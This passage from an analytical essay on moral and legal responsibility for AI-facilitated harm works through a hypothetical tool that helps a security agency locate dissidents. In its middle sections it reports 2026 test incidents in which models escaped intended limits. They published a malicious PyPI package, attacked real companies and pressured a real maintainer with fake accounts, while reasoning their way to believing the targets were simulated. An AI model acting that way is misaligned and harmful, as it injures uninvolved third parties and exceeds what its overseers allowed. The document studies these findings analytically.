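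Either way, the model can't be excused on the grounds that it did only what the contractor asked. If the contractor noticed the function and shipped the product anyway, it took on responsibility for the function. If it didn't notice, it never made an informed choice to sell that part of the product, so its decision to sell does less to weaken the link between the model and the arrests.

### How models treated evidence in the 2026 security tests

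Several incidents in 2026 let researchers test these signs of knowledge against each other. Unlike in the record-matching example, the models did the harmful acts themselves, during tests in which people had asked them to attack computers.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine and find hidden data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently run by security firms that scan new software. The model then used a password that one of these systems had leaked to enter a company's live database.

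The model's chain of thought kept describing the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

The later experiments support the change. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the rest of the transcript, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. So it was able to interpret the evidence correctly but mostly didn't.

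Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, compared with 11% without the extra signs, but it took the harmful step in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan completely, and in 22% of those replays the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

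The activations were less informative. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the activations showed some sign that it also represented them as real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence.

Two other models in the assessment failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. When asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had. Adding a web domain record that showed a years-old business made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut its activity against the company from 69% of replays to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading pages. An internal research model did test whether the internet was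 real, but it wrongly decided that it was a replica and attacked several outsiders. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, though that may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July, when it had deliberately given models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs of one exercise, ten of which included unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

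In August, AISI did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described replays that tried to find out. When a long task outgrows a model's memory, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 facts to that summary, all indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

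When given about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When given all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question, and Järviniemi and colleagues found a clear gap in three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

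Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. They found none for thinking he was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as suspicious, although the year was 2026. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these mistakes, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

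### Whether ignoring the evidence was reckless

Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. The legal meaning is narrower, because the person must consciously disregard the risk.

Some of the runs fit the legal description fairly well, at least functionally. In these, the model mentions in its reasoning that a real person might be affected, and then goes ahead. But explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which models attacked, depending on the model, and the other runs look more like negligence.

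A model's answers to questions are excellent evidence of constructive knowledge, meaning what it should have known, but weaker evidence of actual knowledge. Suppose Mythos 5 says, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. The copy that answered and the copy that attacked were separate runs. The answer proves that the information was available and that the model could draw the right conclusion from it, but not that the attacking copy did so. Similarly, a driver who would admit under questioning that he was too tired to drive may not have thought about it on the road, though he still should have known.

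Wilful blindness fits Mythos 5 more closely in the PyPI incident, since the model repeatedly came across signs that the situation was real and never tested them systematically. Its defender could cite the *Model Penal Code*'s exception for people who actually believe the suspected fact is false. A biased belief can be sincere, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But the model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question was described as private and in only 13% otherwise, which a sincere belief would not easily explain. Mythos 5 may best be described as reckless in some steps and negligent in others. The research model is less blameworthy because it at least tried to check, although its conclusion was also wrong.

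These findings may not apply to other work, because Järviniemi and colleagues studied only security exercises. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Newer models also did better. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which may partly explain their better results. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model usually stated that its tools' results were fabricated.

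The incidents suggest that, in the record-matching example, a reassuring sentence in the chain of thought proves little. If the model saw the comment about the arrest team and wrote "this is surely test data", an investigator should check whether the files supported that conclusion and whether the model also reaches it in replays where nothing depends on the answer.

### Knowledge in fragments

The contractor could also divide the project so that no single conversation reveals its purpose. The model writes code that corrects swapped dates in one session, compares spellings in another, and sorts addresses by police district in a third. In a fourth, it lays out a form with spaces for a name, an offence and a cell number. Each request looks harmless, or nearly so. Anyone who read all four would have about as much reason for concern as the model in the second version.

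The same model may have handled every request without knowing what they had in common, because without a memory shared between sessions, each session has access only to its own input. This changes if the product gives the model such a memory, or if one copy of the model plans the work and assigns the parts to others. The planning copy then knows how the parts fit together, and it isn't excused because its helpers don't.

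The developer may hold the logs of all four sessions. Courts disagree about whether to add together the knowledge of different people in a company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The law required the bank to report cash withdrawals over $10,000, but it didn't report these. An appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew.

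Mr Justice Devlin had taken a different view in an English fraud case, *Armstrong v Strain* (1951), saying that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington likewise refused to let a jury combine innocent fragments of knowledge held by different employees into guilty knowledge on the company's part.

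These decisions can be reconciled. It is reasonable to add facts together if the company had a duty to combine them, as the bank did. Dishonesty and purpose, however, are attitudes towards the facts, and someone has to hold them. So the four sessions could support a claim that the developer should have known about the project, if it had a duty to look for such patterns, but they could not show that it wanted anyone arrested.

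The possible scope of such a duty depends on what a search of the logs can find. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the relevant set. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts automatically, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. For seven months, the company had a record of the attack, but apparently no employee knew about it, so it would be odd to say that Anthropic knew in February. The July discoveries gave it a specific reason to look, and failing to search properly after that would have been much harder to excuse.

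Those transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests and training. Searching customers' conversations for signs of wrongdoing would find more cases like the contractor's, but would also mean monitoring millions of people who have done nothing wrong. The contractor could also evade the search by splitting the work across several accounts, or across several developers' models so that no developer has all the conversations.

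A rule that counted only what employees had actually read would discourage monitoring, because the developer that monitored best would know the most and face the most liability, while one that deleted its logs would escape it. The doctrine of wilful blindness corrects this only if the company suspected something in particular. Constructive knowledge corrects it more fully, since it depends on what a reasonable developer would have monitored and whether it would have acted on warnings from its own automated filters.

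The contractor divided the work, so it knows how the parts fit together. If it divided it to hide the purpose from the model, it resembles someone who carries out a crime through people he has deceived, and the model's ignorance makes the contractor more responsible.

### The lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting

Courts may soon have to decide what an AI company knows about its users' conversations. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured others. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reported that a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court in August 2026. The widow of a man killed in the attack has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it.

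OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the FSU shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's arguments that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The widow's reported reply concerns a different defence. She told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment's protection of free speech to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No court appears to have ruled on these arguments by early December 2026.

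"Could not have known" might mean that the gunman never revealed enough for anyone to guess his plan. That would be a strong defence, because ChatGPT would be in the same position as the model that knew only the format of the lists. The phrase might instead mean that no employee read the conversations, which is probably true of most conversations with ChatGPT. That is a weaker defence if the messages would have alarmed any reasonable person answering them. The transcripts matter more than general statements about how many people use the product. A court would want to know what the gunman had already written when ChatGPT gave each piece of alleged help, and whether he wrote it in one conversation or several.

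The argument about a duty to warn applies to only part of the complaint. American law does not usually require people to warn strangers about someone else's plans, with exceptions such as the duty of therapists that California's highest court recognised in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). But a person with no duty to warn can still have a duty not to help. If the plaintiffs can prove that ChatGPT helped plan the shooting after the gunman had made his intentions clear, they don't need to show that OpenAI should have called the police.

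## Whether being general-purpose lessens responsibility

Even when OpenAI could not have known about a particular user's plans, it can be sure that a few ChatGPT users mean to hurt someone. A kitchen knife manufacturer can be sure that a few of its customers do too, yet hardly anyone blames it for a stabbing. Defenders of AI companies argue that these companies should be treated the same way, because the maker of a tool with many uses is not responsible for what people choose to do with it.

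### The generality defence

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), gives a practical version of this defence. He argues that if the law makes the creators of general-purpose tools liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create them. He would regulate uses instead, especially in risky areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

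That would work well if the contractor in the record-matching example had sold its product to a bank, because a regulator could inspect and fine the bank. It does much less to protect the dissidents, because their persecutor is a state security agency, and the government that would have to regulate the agency may well want the arrests.

Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find the appeal to generality puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why a technology's other uses should override the fact that some of its uses are harmful. A pharmacist who has filled 10,000 prescriptions correctly can't use them to excuse the one he knowingly filled for a poisoner. Grimmelmann and Widder hold that the appeal is persuasive in some circumstances and not in others.

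Good uses do not cancel bad ones, but they can still matter, for example when the maker can't prevent the bad uses without also preventing the good ones. A knife that cuts carrots can also cut a person, so a manufacturer that wanted to prevent all stabbings would have to stop selling knives to cooks. The developer of a general-purpose model faces a similar problem during training, because the same matching skill can be applied to patients or to dissidents. The developer has more options after training, because the model can answer some requests and decline others.

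When a product has common good uses, buying it is also poor evidence that the buyer intends harm. Most people who buy kitchen knives plan to cook, and most people who ask for code that matches records want to clean up duplicates. The contractor's request becomes better evidence once it includes details that few honest customers would add.

Finally, recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, and good uses give the maker a reason to take some risk. Hospitals' need for matching code justifies a model in writing it, but no hospital needs a function that ranks critics of the government, so the defence should fail for that function.

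### Responsibility for downstream software

Programmers constantly reuse each other's work, so computing ethicists have encountered this problem in ordinary software. Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller, in *On Using a Model for Downstream Responsibility*, call the reused software "upstream" and what others build with it "downstream". In their example, a bomb misses its target. Its targeting system contains an off-the-shelf GPS driver, a program that lets a computer use a satellite-navigation unit. The question is whether the programmers who wrote the driver, who may not have foreseen any military use, share responsibility for where the bomb fell.

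Wolf and colleagues offer two models for answering such questions. In the Fixed History Model, responsibility stops with the people who chose and assembled the parts. In the Chained History Model, it also passes back to the people who made a part. *When AI Moves Downstream*, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, gives an example of each. The author of a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a machine can run, has little responsibility for what other people write with it. The author of software that compares a tiny DNA sample with a set of known samples has more, because the data is sensitive and the software has a special purpose.

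Five features of the software help to decide which model fits. Grodzinsky and colleagues apply them to AI in general, and we can apply them to the code in the record-matching example too:

| Feature | AI in general | The matching code |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware | Not relevant | Not close, which weakly favours Chained |
| Risk, which depends on how predictable the software is | Chained | Fixed, since the code does what the contractor expects |
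| Sensitivity of the data | Chained | Chained, since it processes names and addresses |
| Control over who uses it | Chained, since developers have little | Chained, since the model has none once it hands over the code |
| General or special purpose | Fixed | Fixed for plain matching code, Chained for a function that ranks critics |

These results don't settle the question, because Wolf and colleagues leave which feature takes priority to judgement in each case. Grodzinsky and colleagues favour the Chained model for large language models, but mainly because developers choose training data that may contain harmful biases. That is a reason to hold a developer responsible for biased output, but it has little bearing on a security agency's misuse of faultless code.

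Wolf and colleagues think that control over downstream use favours the Fixed model. This is surprising, because Matthias, for example, thinks people are responsible only for what they control, so we might expect more control to mean more responsibility. Wolf and colleagues seem to reason that a developer who restricts harmful uses, for example by contract, has already done its part, while one who releases software to everybody accepts the risk of not knowing who will use it. Grodzinsky and colleagues add that making no attempt to limit harm is an ethical failure in itself.

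On this view, a company should be more careful before publishing its model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, than before offering the model on its own computers. The company can close the contractor's account if it runs the model itself, but it can't take back weights it has published.

Face recognition is a difficult case for the idea that generality favours the Fixed model. Wolf and colleagues discuss the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's remark that "medical" face-recognition software can also become "police" software. If having both uses makes the software general-purpose, its developers escape responsibility for the police use, however easy it was to predict. Wolf and colleagues say we need additional means to resolve the conflict. Asking whether the developers could have foreseen the harmful use seems better than counting the software's uses.

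Developers sometimes argue that they are less responsible for harmful uses because their software has many uses. Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by David Widder and others, who interviewed people working on open-source software for making deepfakes. Some said that the software was merely a tool and that the ethics of each use were up to the user. Some also said that similar software would exist without them, which is the replaceability argument again. Others disagreed and were trying to make harmful uses more difficult.

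### Moral entanglement

Suppose the developer took every reasonable precaution and the guards still beat people whom the agency had located using code the model wrote. The developer's engineers could truthfully say that it wasn't their fault, but it would be strange if they felt no more concerned than anyone else who read about the beatings.

Grodzinsky and colleagues explain this with an idea from the philosopher Trystan Goetze. In a 2022 article, Goetze compares a programmer's relationship with her software to a parent's with her child or a citizen's with her country. A citizen can be ashamed of a war she voted against. Similarly, a programmer can be ashamed of a harm someone did with her software, and accountable for it, without being to blame. Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement" and the responsibility that comes with it "vicarious".

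Kiener's strict answerability applies only to people who had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, and the engineers may not have had one. Entanglement seems to apply to them more easily, because it depends on their relationship with the model they made.

Grodzinsky and colleagues accept the idea but don't want developers to use it to avoid blame. Someone who writes software for hijacking heart pacemakers is directly culpable if an assassin uses it. Developers of systems that learn also have a duty to anticipate problems before release, and if they neglect that duty, their responsibility is more than vicarious.

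In 2023, a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we feel awful about this". Grodzinsky and colleagues read this as regret without acceptance of responsibility. Such regret is easy to express, and entanglement would benefit the detainees only if it led the developer to explain what happened or to change its model.

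### How a model differs from a compiler or a telephone network

Criminal law has traditionally looked for the person who operates a technology. According to an article in Just Security, generative AI makes this harder because it blurs the line between a tool and a seemingly independent actor.

The comparison with a compiler helps the developer most. The contractor needed both a compiler and the model to build its product, and nobody would blame the people who wrote the compiler for the beatings. But a compiler applies the same rules to every program. It normally ignores comments, so a line such as "send hits to the arrest team" doesn't affect what it does. It rejects programs that contain errors, but it can't reject one because of its purpose. A telephone network likewise carries the officer's call in the same way whether or not he is ordering arrests.

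When a general-purpose model writes code for one customer's lists, it processes the comments along with the code, and it can ask a question or decline. Being general-purpose is therefore a weaker defence, because a request may reveal what the customer wants the code for, and the developer no longer has to choose between supplying everyone and supplying nobody.

The abilities vary between products, however. A model that completes lines of code as a programmer types may see only part of one file and have no way to ask questions, which makes it fairly close to a compiler. An agent that works inside the security agency for months is closer to an employee. The ability to decline counts against a helper only if it had some reason to decline. If the contractor describes only the format of the lists, the model has no such reason, and the defence still succeeds.

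### What vigilance would cost

If we blamed developers whenever a model missed a sign of misuse, they would probably train their models to look harder for them and to refuse more requests. Both changes would harm honest users.

A model can use the contractor's files as evidence without conducting surveillance, since the contractor supplied them for the work. It becomes surveillance if the model searches files it doesn't need or reports what it finds to the developer. A reasonable limit is for the model to consider whatever it comes across while doing the job, as a careful programmer would, without looking for more. Customers who expect to be under suspicion may also delete comments and explain less. That would make the model's work worse for honest customers but barely hinder dishonest ones, who can clean up their files in a few minutes.

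A model that refused every project containing words such as "detainee", "petition" and "arrest" would often refuse people who are trying to protect dissidents. These words appear in a security agency's files, but also in those of defence lawyers, journalists and human rights groups, who may need to match lists of missing people against prison records.

Another objection concerns power. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI says it does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason for a model to help both sides of a political campaign, but a poor one for helping an agency beat prisoners. OpenAI itself does not want its models to facilitate torture.

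These objections are strong against general suspicion but much weaker against using evidence the model already has. How much further a model should go depends partly on who else sends it the same request.

### Why an answer works as a policy

A human programmer who receives the contractor's request decides how to respond to one customer. A general-purpose model may receive the same request from thousands of people, and if their messages are identical, it can't distinguish the honest senders from the dishonest ones. Its way of responding therefore works as a policy for all of them.

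*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message. In its example, they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most of them are probably curious or worried about safety, and the answer is easy to find, so the model can tell them what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if they ask for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, because that wording is more clearly a request for something harmful.

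Invented figures show how this reasoning works for the matching code. Suppose 100,000 people ask for it, describing only the format of their lists, and 100 of them are planning persecution. We count the benefit of one honest use as one unit, which might be two weeks of a hospital programmer's time saved and a few mix-ups between patients avoided. One persecution project does 5,000 units of harm, but the code is easy to get elsewhere, so 99 out of 100 such projects would succeed just as well without the model. The model therefore adds an average of 5,000 ÷ 100 = 50 units of harm per misuse.

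If *N* people ask, a share *p* of them mean harm, each honest use has a benefit *b*, and each misuse adds harm *h*, the net benefit of helping everyone is:

*N* × [(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *h*] = 100,000 × (0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 50) = 94,900

Refusing everyone has a net benefit of 0, so on these figures the model should help. It will contribute to about 100 persecution projects, one of which would not have succeeded without it. Helping is better than refusing as long as fewer than about 1 in 51 of the people who ask mean harm. The number of people asking doesn't change this threshold, but it does change the chance of helping a persecutor. A programmer who writes the code once has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, while a model that writes it 100,000 times is almost certain to help at least one.

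Askell and colleagues say that a model should refuse some tasks even if only one requester in a million could use them to harm others, and can do other tasks even if most requesters intend harm. Under the formula, one bad requester in a million would be enough reason to refuse if each misuse added ten million units of harm, but the model should help even if nine requesters in ten intended harm when each misuse added only a tenth of a unit.

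The model can do better if some requests reveal more. Suppose it can see file names and, as in the earlier example, a file named after petition signatories appears in 50 of the 100 harmful projects and 500 of the honest ones. The model could ask those 550 customers what their lists are for. Suppose 490 of the 500 honest customers and five of the other 50 give a satisfactory answer.

| Policy | Honest projects helped | Harmful projects helped | Net benefit |
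|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help everyone | 99,900 | 100 | 94,900 |
| Refuse only the 550 | 99,400 | 50 | 96,900 |
| Question the 550 and help those with a satisfactory answer | 99,890 | 55 | 97,140 |

Asking is the best policy here only because few of the persecutors lie well. If ten or more of the 50 persecutors got through, refusing all 550 customers would be better, even though 500 of them are honest.

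The results depend heavily on the weights. If one persecution project did 100,000 units of harm instead of 5,000, refusing everyone would be slightly better than helping everyone, and we can't determine the right weight by arithmetic.

Some philosophers would reject this calculation because they think no number of small benefits can outweigh a grave injury to one person. Taken strictly, their view also seems to rule out delivery vans, which are convenient for many people but kill some pedestrians. However, most pedestrians also receive deliveries, whereas the dissidents may gain nothing from better hospital records in another country. That difference is a good reason to give the harm a lot of weight and to insist on easy precautions, such as asking a question, but it doesn't seem to justify refusing to write matching code altogether.

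If the model followed the best policy available, it took a justified risk and is not to blame when one of the 55 harmful projects succeeds. The people arrested can still expect the developer to explain why it accepted the risk. Blame is appropriate if the policy was bad, for example if the developer learned that one requester in 20 meant harm and changed nothing.

Holding the model responsible is also appropriate if it treated an unusual request as an ordinary one. Nearly everyone who asks for matching code is honest, but by the earlier figures, five out of six customers whose files include a comment mentioning an arrest team are not. If the model has read such a comment, the honesty of customers whose files contain nothing like it is not a good reason to treat the request as ordinary.

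### What Anthropic tells its models

Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. They generally consider direct harm worse than harm a model facilitates through someone else's free actions. They also hold a model to a higher standard for unrequested output than for requested output.

One illustration of the difference between direct and facilitated harm compares two locksmiths. One breaks into a house, and the other teaches a lockpicking class to someone who then breaks into a house. The burglar is more culpable, though both may have acted wrongly. But the two also differ in that the teacher passes on a general skill, while the burglar chooses a particular house. Suppose another locksmith cuts a key to that house for a stranger who says he is going to rob it. This locksmith only facilitates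 the burglary, yet he seems much worse than the teacher and not much better than the burglar.

Responsibility therefore depends on how closely the help fits a known crime, as well as on who commits it. Plain matching code is like the lockpicking class, while code that the model writes after hearing about the beatings is more like the key. Similarly, Askell and colleagues also advise that a model explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says he wants to kill his sister with it.

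In their example, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments is more culpable if he does it on his own initiative than if the client told him to. But the client's instruction excuses him partly because it is the client's money. The contractor has no comparable right to put the dissidents at risk, so its request does less to excuse the model.

The distinction is more useful for identifying who decided on the harmful part. If the model adds a function that puts the petition's organisers first, the contractor may never have considered including one. The distinction is harder to apply to agents, because a contractor who says only "build the product" has given an instruction but left the model to choose most of the functions.

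Askell and colleagues also list factors for weighing a possible harm, including its probability, its severity, how many people it affects and the counterfactual impact of the model's help. A decision about policy should consider counterfactual impact, which is why 5,000 units became 50 in the calculation. Using it in the same way to reduce blame would be a mistake, because that would repeat the replaceability argument.

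Anthropic's guidelines tell the model that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that it need not act as the last line of defence because Anthropic and its business customers can have their own safeguards. Relying on those safeguards is reasonable only if they exist. If the contractor relies on the model to refuse improper work, and the model relies on the contractor to check its customers, improper work may go unchecked.

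### What OpenAI and Microsoft tell theirs

The October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI expected AI to become a foundational technology like basic internet infrastructure, and gave this as a reason for having few rules that customers can't override. This reasoning is close to the generality defence. But the document also sets "red lines", including never letting anyone use the models to facilitate torture, persecution or mass surveillance. Telephone companies don't promise this about phone calls, so OpenAI was not treating its models purely as infrastructure.

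OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds the red lines unchanged. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and business customers can change.

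According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A model that is shown only the format of a list cannot be certain that it will never facilitate persecution, but it can account for what its information should lead it to expect. This foreseeability standard is close to constructive knowledge.

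Mowshowitz also reports a new rule that a model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. The rule closes a loophole in the distinction between direct and facilitated harm, because a model that plans a harmful project is not excused by giving the worst part to another model.

Under another rule, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. The rule addresses the mistake that Claude models made in the 2026 security tests. But the contractor could exploit the exception by telling the model that the names on its lists are invented.

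Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules seem to give the same result in the clearest versions of the record-matching example. A model should write the code if it knows only the format, and refuse if the contractor describes the beatings. The results might differ if the only clue is the file name. The October 2025 Model Spec tells models to follow instructions unless these fall into specific categories, so the model has to decide whether the project counts as persecution. Askell and colleagues' method of weighing probability against severity handles a 1 in 11 chance more easily. But they acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to identify, which would help anyone judging the model's conduct afterwards.

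Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* sets behavioural boundaries for the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes the 37-page document as focused on human control and intended to guide model development in 2027 and beyond.

Human control protects people from a model that acts on its own. That alone does not protect the dissidents, because humans made every important decision in their case. To protect the dissidents, a rule would also have to specify which people a model should help, and with what.

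Published rules are better evidence of what a developer foresaw than of how its model behaved. A company that forbids its models to help with persecution can hardly claim later that it never foresaw the possibility. But Constantin reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude might not always meet their ideals. To find out whether a model followed the rules in a particular case, an investigator needs a record of its inputs and outputs.

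## How liability is divided and proved along the supply chain

Even a complete record showing that a model broke its developer's rules would not by itself get the detainees any compensation. A model owns nothing and nobody can sue one, so a court that wants to compensate them for the model's part in their injuries has to make a person or a company pay.

### Why the model's share falls on people and companies

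*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that dividing responsibility along the supply chain is more than a legal convenience. Somebody has to choose what a machine-learning system will learn to do before it can be trained. Other people choose the training data, the product and the requests, so every output follows from a series of human decisions. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The developer weights the die without choosing which side comes up, and it is responsible for the kinds of harm it could foresee. The closer the actual output is to what a party intended or foresaw, the more responsibility that party bears.

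This explains well why there is always someone to sue, but it is less helpful for deciding how much they should pay. We can learn a good deal from a request for a function that ranks critics of the government, but nothing about this petition from the decision to train a model to predict text, because that decision lies behind everything the model writes.

California has made part of this reasoning law. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the model added a function that puts the petition's organisers first, though nobody asked for one, neither the developer nor the contractor could defend against a California claim by saying that the model did this on its own. The statute does not itself make either of them liable, and they could still argue that they had not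 foreseen the function, that it made no difference to the arrests, or that someone else was more at fault.

### Dividing an award between the defendants

Suppose a court awards one detainee $1 million: $400,000 for medical bills and lost wages, and $600,000 for pain and distress. It finds the agency 60% at fault, the contractor 30% and the developer 10%. The developer is at fault in this version because the model wrote the code even after reading the comment about the arrest team. The agency belongs to a foreign state and refuses to pay.

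Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the detainee the whole $1 million award. She can collect from any of them, but no more than $1 million in total. She would probably choose the developer, which has the most money. The developer could then claim contributions from the others. If the court splits the agency's unpaid $600,000 between the two companies in proportion to their fault, the contractor ends up paying $750,000 and the developer $250,000.

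Under comparative fault, the court assigns a percentage of the fault to everyone involved, including the victim if she was careless. Signing a petition is not careless, so this victim's share is zero. Many American states combine comparative fault with several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own percentage. California applies joint liability to financial losses and several liability to pain and distress.

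| Rule | Contractor pays | Developer pays | Detainee receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $750,000 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| California's mixture | $480,000 | $160,000 | $640,000 |
| Several only | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The facts and the percentages are the same in every row. What differs is who bears the loss when the agency doesn't pay.

People usually object that joint liability makes rich defendants pay for other people's wrongs. If the contractor went bankrupt, a developer that was 10% at fault would owe the full $1 million. Several liability also has an odd result here. The companies were careless because they ignored the risk that the agency would hurt people, yet the agency's violence reduces what they pay. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, avoids this. Under its rule, someone who is liable for failing to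 protect a person from a specific risk of deliberate harm also owes the share of whoever did the harm. That seems right for the contractor. It is harsher on the developer, though no harsher than the rule for a careless security firm that lets a burglar in.

Juries set the percentages by comparing how careless each party was and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm. Shapley values also add up to a whole, but they leave out carelessness, so a court could use them only as evidence about causation.

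### Makers of components

American product liability law has a separate rule for companies that supply parts. A supplier is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in integrating the part into a product and that integration made the product defective. A company that only supplies sound bolts, for example, does not have to inspect the machines that contain them.

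If the model was given only the format of the lists and its code works properly, this rule protects the developer, who then pays nothing. Under joint liability, the contractor could then owe the whole $1 million. The rule would not defeat a claim that the developer was careless to supply this particular customer, because that claim is about conduct rather than a defective part.

The part about fitting components together could matter more as models do more of the work. A model that wrote one matching function has hardly helped to design the product, but an agent told to "build the product" may have designed most of it. Suppliers of underlying technology already face claims. Hilbert reports that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed foundational technology while knowing the risks.

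Product liability also requires a defect, which is harder to show when the contractor's product found the right people. A defect would be easier to show if the product confused a signatory with another woman of the same name and the guards beat her instead. Product liability law may therefore give the woman arrested by mistake a stronger claim than the people the agency meant to find.

### The EU's AI Act

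The EU's AI Act sets out companies' duties, while a separate law covers compensation for injuries. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) divides the companies covered by the Act into model providers, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further), integrators and deployers. He argues that duties should be assigned according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability.

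The provider of a general-purpose model (the developer in the record-matching example) must document how it built and tested the model and tell integrators what they need to know to use it safely. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. An integrator that builds a high-risk system must manage the system's risks and design it to keep logs automatically. The deployer of such a system must arrange human oversight and keep the logs for at least six months.

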